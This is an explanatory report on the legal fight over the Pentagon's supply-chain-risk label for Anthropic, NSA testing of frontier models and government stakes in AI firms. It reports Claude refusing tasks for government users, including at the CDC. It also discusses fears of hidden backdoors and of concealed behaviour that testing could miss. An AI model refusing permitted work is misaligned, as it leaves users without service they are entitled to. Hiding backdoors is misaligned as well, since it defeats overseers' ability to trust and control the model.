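The formal paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a memo on 2 March explaining the risk, Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received its notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract: "I think we are very close here."

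### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth used two statutes at once. Both let an agency exclude a technology supplier without going through debarment, but their wording differs. The table compares them, using Lin's order and the D.C. Circuit's ruling on the other half of the dispute, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
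| Origin | A Pentagon power that Congress created after a 2010 review of threats to military technology | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, for agencies generally |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
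| What the agency can do | Exclude a supplier from national-security systems and the technology that goes into them | Bar contracts with a supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work |
| Findings the agency must make | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| The supplier's chance to respond | The statute gives none in advance, though the Constitution may require it | Before the decision, or as soon as practicable afterwards if the threat is urgent |
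| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Under § 3252 the Pentagon must also tell Congress which milder measures it considered and why they would not work. Neither statute supports a ban on all commercial dealings with a supplier, and the government's lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for one. Anthropic had said from the start that § 3252 covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Zvi quotes its March statement in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*.

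Because each statute sends challenges to a different court, Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. Lin ruled first, on 26 March, blocking Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation while the case continued, but leaving the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by ordinary means. The administration then removed the supply-chain-risk labels and allowed government employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

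On 8 April, however, three judges on the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the § 4713 designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. The Pentagon could therefore keep Claude out of its own work, but nobody could enforce the wider ban.

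### Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk?

Michael made the Pentagon's whole case for the § 3252 designation in a four-page memo dated three days after Hegseth announced the designation. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. He argued that the Pentagon would be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors.

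Anthropic answered with sworn evidence that it had no such access. A deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. The company can only train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before approving. The government produced nothing to rebut this. By the summer, its lawyers had stopped defending the claim about mid-battle interference and conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other opaque AI model.

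That left the possibility that Anthropic would hide something in a future version. Any developer poses this risk, since tests may not catch behaviour that someone has deliberately concealed. But the Pentagon singled out Anthropic because it no longer trusted the company, citing the company's attitude in the negotiations and the press. Lin found no basis for inferring that a company that openly insisted on contract terms would secretly poison a model. She read § 3252 as covering covert attacks by adversaries, and thought that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking awkward questions or bargaining stubbornly.

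She also found that Hegseth had only recited the statutory phrase about less intrusive measures. His letters to congressional committees did not discuss any. The obvious milder measure was to stop buying Claude and write the exclusion into particular contracts. The government replied that this would not cover cases where Anthropic was a subcontractor and its technology was part of another company's product. That is a fair concern, but Michael had not mentioned it in his memo, and ordinary procurement rules already allow the government to restrict subcontractors.

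On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic openly builds restrictions into Claude, so the ruling did not need a theory of secret sabotage. Anthropic trains the model to follow a constitution, a written set of principles, and admits that its restrictions stop Claude from doing things the company wants to prevent. Katsas wrote that these restrictions had blocked tasks for government users more than once. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform when needed.

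To count this as a supply-chain risk, Katsas had to read § 4713 as covering open conduct without ill intent. The test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, he took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean declining to grant something. On that reading, a developer that trains its model to refuse a task manipulates a product's design to deny its use.

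Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point. She concluded from the text and the legislative history that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She also thought the majority's definition was too broad, because under it a contractor willing and able to enforce a limit the Pentagon considers unreasonable would pose not just a risk of manipulation but a certainty. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May she called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government".

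The wording gives Katsas some support. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had earlier written "an adversary", and a supplier can extract data without malice. But judges usually read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it, and a disagreement over licence terms fits poorly in a list that starts with sabotage. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

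The practical consequences also favour Henderson's reading. Software companies routinely limit what their products do. A mapping firm might disable its service in a war zone, and a cloud provider might cap how many people can use an account. Both would be deliberately denying some use of their products. An agency would still have to find that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are unavailable, but these requirements give a supplier little protection if judges defer heavily to the Pentagon on security.

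The two judges' accounts of the facts differ mostly in emphasis. Lin discussed refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude instead of Claude Gov, the version made for national-security users. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The argument over the military operation began when an unnamed Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a software supplier, questioned the use of Claude. Amodei then assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Neither incident looks like sabotage. But a commander could reasonably say that the reason for a refusal doesn't matter during a battle, and that the military needs to find out about a supplier's doubts before one starts.

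Even that argument supports a narrower decision than the one Hegseth made. Katsas and Rao said at the hearing that AI models are unpredictable and a "black box", but that is also true of the models made by the rivals the Pentagon was turning to.

### Was it punishment for speaking out?

Both courts agreed that Anthropic's public advocacy on AI safety was protected speech and that the government had seriously harmed the company. They disagreed about whether the speech had caused the harm.

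In her judgment of 27 August, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology and rhetoric one day after Amodei criticised the government's position. Michael had listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen, and Lin treated this as direct evidence of motive. A company's manner towards the press has no obvious bearing on the risk of a backdoor. Officials had also announced the security measure on social media before writing down the findings that the law requires, and Lin concluded that they did so to make a public example of Anthropic.

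Katsas looked at a longer period. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), a post by the law professor Eugene Volokh, quotes his reasoning at length. He noted that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a large contract in July 2025. The Pentagon also kept negotiating after Amodei published a long article about AI weapons in January 2026, and acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. Katsas acknowledged Hegseth's "pungent statements" but thought such rhetoric was a poor guide to whether an official act is lawful. In the same post, Hegseth complained that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations, which Katsas read as a complaint about the contract.

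The same timeline can support Lin, because Anthropic had also insisted on its two prohibitions for years while the Pentagon gave it clearances and praise. Neither its opinions nor its terms were new in February. The Pentagon had issued a new demand, and Amodei answered on 26 February with a statement that refused it and criticised the policy behind it. Timing alone cannot show whether the refusal or the criticism provoked the ban.

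Michael's friendly email of 4 March gives some support to each side. Two days earlier he had described an unacceptable threat, and Lin found the email difficult to reconcile with that. If the Pentagon really feared secret sabotage, a signed contract would not have made Anthropic safe. But the email helps the government on speech, because it suggests that officials would have taken Anthropic back once it accepted their terms, even if it kept its opinions. Lin replied that officials might have been happy to make a quiet deal after punishing the company in public.

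The government's lawyers made their position harder to defend by arguing in San Francisco that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. If so, accepting "all lawful uses" on 27 February would not have removed the risk, which makes it difficult to say that refusing the term was the real reason for the designation. Katsas's reading of § 4713 avoids this problem. If Anthropic's open restrictions are themselves the risk, the contract dispute can also be the basis for the security finding.

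The scope of the government's actions is better evidence of its motive than their timing. A refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms can explain why the Pentagon excluded Claude from its own systems, but not why the housing-finance regulator had to stop using Claude or why a firm that makes boots for the army could not buy a subscription for its accountants. The claim of retaliation is therefore strong against Trump's government-wide order and Hegseth's commercial boycott, and weaker against the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain.

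The Pentagon's treatment of OpenAI, which announced its own deal to supply AI hours after the ban, is another clue. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called the safety arrangements in that deal "safety theater" and said the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump. He was angry and had just lost a customer to a competitor, so his account is weak evidence. If OpenAI accepted "all lawful uses" in full, the Pentagon held both companies to the same rule, but if it obtained effective limits like the ones Anthropic wanted, the contract dispute would not explain the ban well.

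The courts also disagreed about notice. Anthropic had known for weeks that the Pentagon disliked its terms, but it did not see the factual case against it until after it had sued. Lin held that Anthropic should have had a chance to reply before the Pentagon acted. She relied on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier in favour of Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. With a chance to reply, Anthropic could quickly have corrected the mistake about backdoors. The D.C. Circuit thought it was enough that the Pentagon notified Anthropic promptly and let it contest the exclusion afterwards, which the statute allows when the threat is urgent. The six-month phase-out makes the urgency harder to believe, although replacing software across classified networks does take time.

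### How both rulings can stand

The D.C. Circuit's decision did not overturn Lin's, because appeals from a federal district court in California go to the Ninth Circuit. The D.C. Circuit, in turn, does not have to follow a district judge's ruling. Miller (2026) reported in *Anthropic touts district court win in appellate blacklisting fight* that the government urged the D.C. Circuit to give Lin's August judgment no weight.

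The two results are compatible on the statutes. A company can fall outside § 3252, which covers adversaries who subvert systems, and still fall under § 4713, which covers any person who manipulates a product. The courts also reviewed different acts. Lin reviewed the president's order, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the § 4713 exclusion. The findings about motive are harder to reconcile, because the same man signed both designations on the same day after the same dispute.

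The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for Pentagon work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*), but it cannot stop those contractors from using Claude for anything else. According to *Supply chain risk stories* (Gellis and Masnick), Lin made her injunction permanent and set aside Hegseth's action, so the president's order does not bind other agencies. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left every agency free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

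A narrow legal ban can still have a wider effect. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that government contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Separating Pentagon work from other work costs money, so a cautious contractor may drop the products altogether.

The law scholars Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) predicted on 2 March, in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, that the designation would not last. They were right about the sweeping version that Hegseth had announced on social media. But he signed the formal determination the next day, and the part of it that rested on § 4713 has survived so far.

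The D.C. Circuit's decision may not stand. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full court. It argued that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take it because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are suggestive at best.

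The government also appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, where both sides agreed to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal her August judgment too. If the two appeals courts disagree about whether Hegseth retaliated, the Supreme Court would have a good reason to take up the question.

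### Can the government choose a model's politics?

The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic was partly about Claude's values. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that Michael complained on television that the company had "a different policy preference that is baked into the model" through its constitution. The government already had a purchasing rule about values in AI models, Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which Trump signed in July 2025. It covers large language models, which are text-generating models such as Claude and ChatGPT.

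The order requires agencies to buy only models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions accurately and admits uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that it does not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If a supplier breaks these terms and does not correct the fault in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier the cost of removing the model.

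The White House budget office followed in December 2025 with guidance telling agencies to write the two principles into new contracts and, where practicable, existing ones. The guidance relies mainly on suppliers providing their acceptable-use policy, documents describing the model and how to use it, and a way for users to report bad answers. Agencies can ask for more, such as bias test results, but the guidance discourages them from demanding trade secrets like a model's weights. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

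There is a reasonable case for such a rule. A buyer can specify what it buys, and the order leaves companies free to sell any model they like to the public. Trump's main example was an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. Such images are historically inaccurate, whatever one thinks of diversity programmes. A civil servant who asks for a summary of a bill should also not get a lecture about it, from the left or the right. Suppliers can comply largely by disclosing how they instruct and test their models, so the government need not rule on every answer.

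The order is less neutral in its choice of examples. It names one ideology, DEI, as a dogma, and its description of DEI includes unconscious bias and systemic racism. Social scientists disagree about how much each of these explains, and the disagreement is partly factual. If an official asks a model why two groups of loan applicants have different refusal rates, a truthful answer might mention evidence of discrimination, evidence of differences in income, and doubts about both. The order gives a supplier a reason to shorten the part about discrimination. A later president could replace the list with one that names climate scepticism or nationalism, which would push suppliers in the opposite political direction.

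A useful model has to decide which requests to refuse and which facts to treat as settled, so developers cannot avoid the problem by training a model with no values. Tech Policy Press complained that nobody knows what "partisan or ideological judgments" means as a contract term. Officials can use a vague term to find fault with a company they already dislike. The vagueness also encourages suppliers to guess what would please officials, which may matter more than any cancelled contract because there is no record of it.

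The effect could spread to the public, since a developer may find it cheaper to adjust one model for everyone than to maintain two. This is not inevitable, because Anthropic has already made a separate version of Claude for national-security customers, and a company can change the instructions it gives a model for one client without retraining it. Smaller suppliers may have less choice.

The courts have not settled how far such a rule can go. Anthropic argued in San Francisco that the government had retaliated against its speech and discriminated against its viewpoint, but Lin decided the case on retaliation and did not reach the viewpoint claim. An agency that wanted to show good faith could publish pairs of questions that differ only in the party or politician named, and run them on every model it considers. A model that praises one side's tax plan and mocks the other's would fail under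 any administration. A purchasing office could use this test without deciding who is right about unconscious bias.

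## What changes when security agencies test AI models before release?

A government that buys or restricts frontier models needs to know what they can do. Until June 2026 the main federal tester was CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that five developers had agreed to let CAISI examine their models and that it had completed more than 40 evaluations before release. Two presidential directives that June gave the leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), a Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications, breaks into foreign networks and protects the government's most sensitive systems.

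### What the June order says

President Trump signed the first directive on 2 June, and the Federal Register published it three days later as Executive Order 14409. The order applies to any "covered frontier model", meaning a model whose hacking ability passes an unspecified threshold. Because hacking ability is the only criterion, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at attacking computers would not qualify.

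The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to set the threshold and design the tests. CISA helps civilian agencies and companies defend their networks. The agencies' main task was to build a classified benchmark for measuring how well a model can attack computers. The NSA's director makes the final determination after consulting CISA and White House officials. The wording doesn't make clear whether the director chooses the threshold, decides which models exceed it, or both. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may never see its own result.

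A developer that takes part can ask whether an unfinished model is likely to qualify as a covered model. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as banks and power companies, which get it early to repair their own systems. The developer can also help choose these partners. The public release comes later, so a company that gave officials a model on 1 March and its partners on 31 March might not sell it to the public until May.

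An earlier draft proposed 90 days. Sacks, who had opposed that draft, called the shorter period a "game changer" because it let developers take part without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). Taking part causes no delay if a company would have spent the month on its own final tests anyway.

The order does not let an agency block a release, and it sets no penalty for refusing a test. A developer whose model scores far above the threshold may still release it the next day. But a developer that cooperates fully and completes the review could still get an export letter like Anthropic's.

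### What the memorandum adds

On 5 June Trump signed a second directive, for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other departments that work on national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires them to give their staff the best commercial models without delay and to buy from several suppliers.

It also tells the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, together with the NSA, the Pentagon and the Energy Department, to form partnerships with willing AI companies by 3 October. The partnerships are meant to protect advanced models from theft, including by distillation, and the partners may share intelligence about threats, vet staff, attack models in joint exercises and secure data centres. By the same date, the intelligence director and the Pentagon, acting through the NSA, had to submit standard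 methods for testing AI used in national security. These methods may be classified, so outsiders would have trouble noticing a missed deadline.

No section assigns the FBI anything to build with AI companies, although its director is an addressee and the general instructions to intelligence agencies cover its intelligence branch. A classified annex may contain further instructions.

The memorandum makes testing harder to separate from government purchasing. It orders agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly show a "pattern of conduct" against its policies. One policy is that no company may be able to disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. The Pentagon had raised the same concern about Anthropic. Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year for purposes that include testing and sharing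 threat intelligence, so a company could lose most of its government sales and still hand over its models for inspection.

The memorandum also forbids agencies to use AI for unlawful surveillance or to embed ideological bias in it, and it makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), dismissed the memorandum's assurances about constitutional rights as "lip service". The memorandum does not create an outside body to check compliance, so the criticism has some merit.

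### Who tests models now?

The NSA formally decides which models count under the order. The order never mentions CAISI and gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role.

In June the press reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter to two White House officials (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He welcomed the NSA's expertise but wanted the agency to work with CAISI, and pointed out that CAISI had publicly warned businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

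The White House then planned to bring over three of CAISI's senior officials, who would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

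CAISI still has a role, under a new name. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that Trump officially renamed AI "super intelligence" in September. The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing. The centre is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring how much a model improves what its users can do. NIST also lists an entry on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, so the halt to publication is not complete. The halt seems to apply mainly to findings about American models, and anyone checking whether the government treats American companies alike would need those findings.

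Officials finalised the voluntary framework in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Unlike the benchmark, it is not classified, but the White House decided not to publish it, Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported. Some details emerged after officials discussed a draft with large developers on 4 August. In Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), people briefed on the meetings said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but does not define either phrase. This scope is vaguer than the order's test of hacking ability, and possibly much wider. During a review, a high-security facility would hold the model, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Officials asked for versions as close as possible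 to the final product.

Protect Democracy, a group that opposes abuses of executive power, sued in September to obtain the framework. The government sent the group 132 pages with almost everything blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

It is therefore hard to know how much testing takes place. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said his agency wanted "access to all the models", but did not say whether any developer had supplied an unreleased one, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). As far as is publicly known, the NSA had not named a covered model or reported a result by early December.

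### Should a spy agency do the testing?

The NSA knows which techniques foreign hackers use and which networks they try to enter. Its staff have security clearances and work in secure buildings where they can let a model attack a realistic copy of a military network. A civilian office would have to borrow much of this or spend years building it.

Secrecy can also make a test better. Developers could train on public tasks, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would then be a poor measure of a model's real ability. A realistic task might also be built around a flaw that nobody has fixed yet, and publishing it would help attackers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that examining a model before it goes on sale may uncover dangerous uses. It also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models would attract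 hackers.

Secret standards hide honest mistakes as well as dishonest decisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the agency can catch an error.

The NSA is also a customer. It has been using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones, Defense One reported, citing the New York Times. Because the NSA hacks foreign networks, it may want early access to a powerful model and a later release for everyone else. When a model finds an unknown flaw during a test, the agency can pass it on for repair or keep it for spying. The June order sets up a clearinghouse to get such flaws patched, but the NSA helps to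 run it.

The NSA's experience of attacking networks is a large part of what qualifies it to run a test, and none of this is evidence that it has rigged one. Restrictions can also work against the agency's interests, as when parts of it lost access to Mythos 5 in June because of the export controls on Anthropic. The conflict of interest is a reason to let the NSA measure a model's abilities but have somebody else decide what to do about the result.

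The NSA is part of the Pentagon, and its director works under Hegseth, who designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. If the NSA next declared an Anthropic model over the secret threshold, the company could not tell whether the model had actually crossed it.

### A firm that fails a test it cannot see

In a hypothetical example, a developer called Tamarack has its model tested on a benchmark of 100 tasks. In each task, the model tries to break into a copy of a real network. A model "fails" the benchmark, and is covered, if it succeeds in 40 or more tasks.

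Tamarack's model succeeds in about 36 per cent of such tasks in the company's own tests, and in 42 per cent when the NSA runs the benchmark once. Tamarack learns by phone that the model is covered, but is not told the score, the threshold or the tasks.

The result could be wrong in at least two ways. First, the model could have been lucky. If the tasks are independent, a model with a true success rate of 36 per cent will still reach 40 or more nearly one time in four. Second, the tasks could be badly chosen. Suppose that five of them use old flaws for which attack code has been online for years, and the model remembered code that any attacker could have looked up. Without those five, the model succeeded in 37 tasks out of 95, or 39 per cent, which is below the 40 per cent threshold. The NSA could overlook this problem for months, though Tamarack might spot it in an hour if it saw the tasks.

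The order does not require Tamarack to do anything next. But its investors may hear that the government considers the model dangerous, a federal customer may pause a contract, and the company doesn't know whether the Commerce Department will see the score. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology-policy group, wrote when the order appeared, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." He is largely right, although the NSA would find it hard to test an unreleased model without its developer's help, so the label becomes unavoidable only once a model is on sale.

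Several safeguards would help Tamarack without giving the tasks away:

- The NSA could run the benchmark several times and report a range. This deals with luck and costs little.
- It could publish a few retired tasks and its scoring method, so that developers could estimate their own results.
- Tamarack could nominate employees with security clearances to see the tasks its model solved. They would have found the five old flaws. A small company may have nobody with a clearance, in which case an outside assessor could look on its behalf.
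- A second team could repeat a disputed test within a fixed time, say ten days, and give written reasons with the secret parts removed.
- The NSA could give an independent reviewer every developer's scores. Only this would reveal whether a rival with 44 had escaped the label.

The same checks would catch the opposite mistake, in which a dangerous model scores 35 because the tasks were badly chosen or the testers did not know how to draw out its full abilities. That error is worse for the public, and no company would complain about it.

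### Outside assessors and trusted partners

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, published its proposals for the order in October. It wants the Pentagon to appoint outside assessors from among the federally funded research and development centres, institutes that work for the government under long-term agreements. It names MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't take money from the developers whose models they would assess. They would supply evidence, and federal agencies would still make the final decision.

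An assessor like this would probably have caught Tamarack's five old flaws. It would be less useful against political pressure, because these centres depend on the agencies they would be checking. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* explains that each must have a long-term relationship with the agency that supports it. A laboratory that gets most of its income from the Pentagon may hesitate to tell the Pentagon that it has misjudged a company Hegseth dislikes. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* separately proposes a new centre for the Commerce Department. That would at least put the second opinion in another department, although Commerce has its own interest in the answer because it also issues export letters.

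The Federation also wants NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners. The order has none, and early access is valuable. A bank that gets a model a month before its competitors can find and repair its own weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. The criteria would be based on what an organisation does. For example, any company that runs a power grid above a certain size might qualify. A rule like that would make it much harder to reward a friendly company, and officials could publish it without revealing anything about the tests.

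Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, have written to the administration urging it to go further and require federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

### Does "voluntary" mean voluntary?

The law firm Ropes & Gray called the order "voluntary in form" in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). A developer can refuse a test without breaking any rule, but the government requesting the test can also cancel the developer's contracts under the June memorandum or require an export licence by letter. OpenAI agreed to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 more than a month before the voluntary framework existed.

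If a developer openly refused testing and faced no consequences, that would be good evidence that the scheme is voluntary, but there is no public example. Companies also have their own reasons to take part. They get warnings about foreign hackers and help securing their data centres, and a government test may reassure customers. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to testing in 2024, when nobody was sending export letters about models.

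The pressure may also affect what companies research. In December a news report suggested that the NSA had asked American AI companies to pause or narrow their work on cryptography, the mathematics behind secret codes. The agency did not say whether it had (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). There could be good security reasons for such a request, but a company would find it awkward to refuse the agency that will test its next model.

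There is some evidence of uneven treatment, most clearly for open-weight models, which anybody can download and run. The framework exempts them, so two American models with the same hacking ability are treated differently if one developer sells access and the other gives its model away. This is backwards on security grounds, because a company can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall an open one. On the day officials told developers about the exemption, Cairncross said he wanted American open models to be the preferred choice of "planet Earth", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Helping these models compete abroad is a legitimate economic aim and does not single out a company, but it does not explain why the government would not want to test them.

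Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes small developers' frustration at being left out while larger companies learned the rules. This hurts small companies that are catching up, because they cannot plan for a review whose terms only their larger competitors have read. It may not affect many other small developers today, because their models are too weak to be covered.

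The government has also treated Anthropic inconsistently, sometimes in the company's favour. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the NSA was already using Mythos in April, while the rest of the Pentagon was supposed to be getting rid of Anthropic's products. The two positions can be reconciled, since a closely watched experiment is less risky than relying on a model in battle. But it is still odd for the Pentagon to call a supplier a threat to its systems while one of its agencies uses that supplier's most powerful model to check the defences of military networks.

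## What happens if the government owns part of the companies it regulates?

A government that both tests and buys a company's models already has two interests to reconcile. If it also owned shares in the company, it would gain or lose money whenever it approved or restricted a model. As of early December 2026, the US government had no known stake in OpenAI or Anthropic, but it had acquired shares in 41 other companies during Trump's second term, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

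No agency publishes an official list of the government's stakes in companies, so the exact number is uncertain (Ehsan, 2026, *Trump’s Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies*). The Wall Street Journal counted 43 deals involving shares or warrants (rights to buy shares later on agreed terms), and the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that they involved about $30 billion, according to a Chinese summary (金融界, 2026, *特朗普政府持股版图横跨40多家公司，投入约300亿美元！*). More deals may follow, as a new Pentagon unit nicknamed "Deal Team Six" can make deals worth up to $200 billion (Taylor-Kale, 2026, *Trump administration’s dealing in companies is on shaky ground*).

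### Which deals exist, and which are only talk?

OpenAI raised the idea of a government stake with the White House more than a year before the talks became public, according to *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026). In April 2026, the company published a plan for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in frontier developers and businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns to American households.

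In early June Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take a 50 per cent stake in developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A few days later Trump confirmed that his officials were also considering stakes (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). Trump described the public becoming "a partner with the companies" and said that he and Sanders were not far apart on the economics.

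On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had held early talks about giving the government a 5 per cent stake. Altman's idea was that the other leading developers would each give 5 per cent to US sovereign funds as well, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). A source told Reuters that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026).

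Trump ruled out nationalising the AI developers in an interview with TIME (2026) on 28 September. When the interviewers asked why the government did not take shares in them, as it had in Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that," but gave no terms (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

By late November, Trump had told the New York Post that he had thought about asking the chipmaker Nvidia for shares and that it was "probably not too late" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump Is Seriously Considering a US Government Stake in Nvidia, Semafor Reports*). Senior officials told Semafor to take the idea seriously, but Trump had not yet raised it with the company.

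The table separates these ideas from the deals that the government has actually made.

| Company | What the government gets | Legal basis | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9% of the shares, and a warrant for about 5% more | The CHIPS Act, which funds chip factories, and a related defence award | Completed in August 2025; a shareholder is suing |
| US Steel | A "golden share" with vetoes | The president's power to block foreign takeovers | Completed in June 2025 |
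| IBM, GlobalFoundries and seven other quantum-computing firms | Shares in return for $2.013 billion in grants | Commerce Department grants | Announced in May 2026 |
| Nvidia and AMD | Part of the revenue from some chip sales to China | Export licences at first, then an import tariff | Agreed in August 2025 and changed since |
| OpenAI | 5% of the shares | Probably needs an act of Congress | Reported offer |
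| Other leading AI developers | 5% each | The same | Altman's reported suggestion |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and others | 50% each | A new law | Sanders's proposal |
| Nvidia | Shares, amount unstated | None stated | Trump is considering it |

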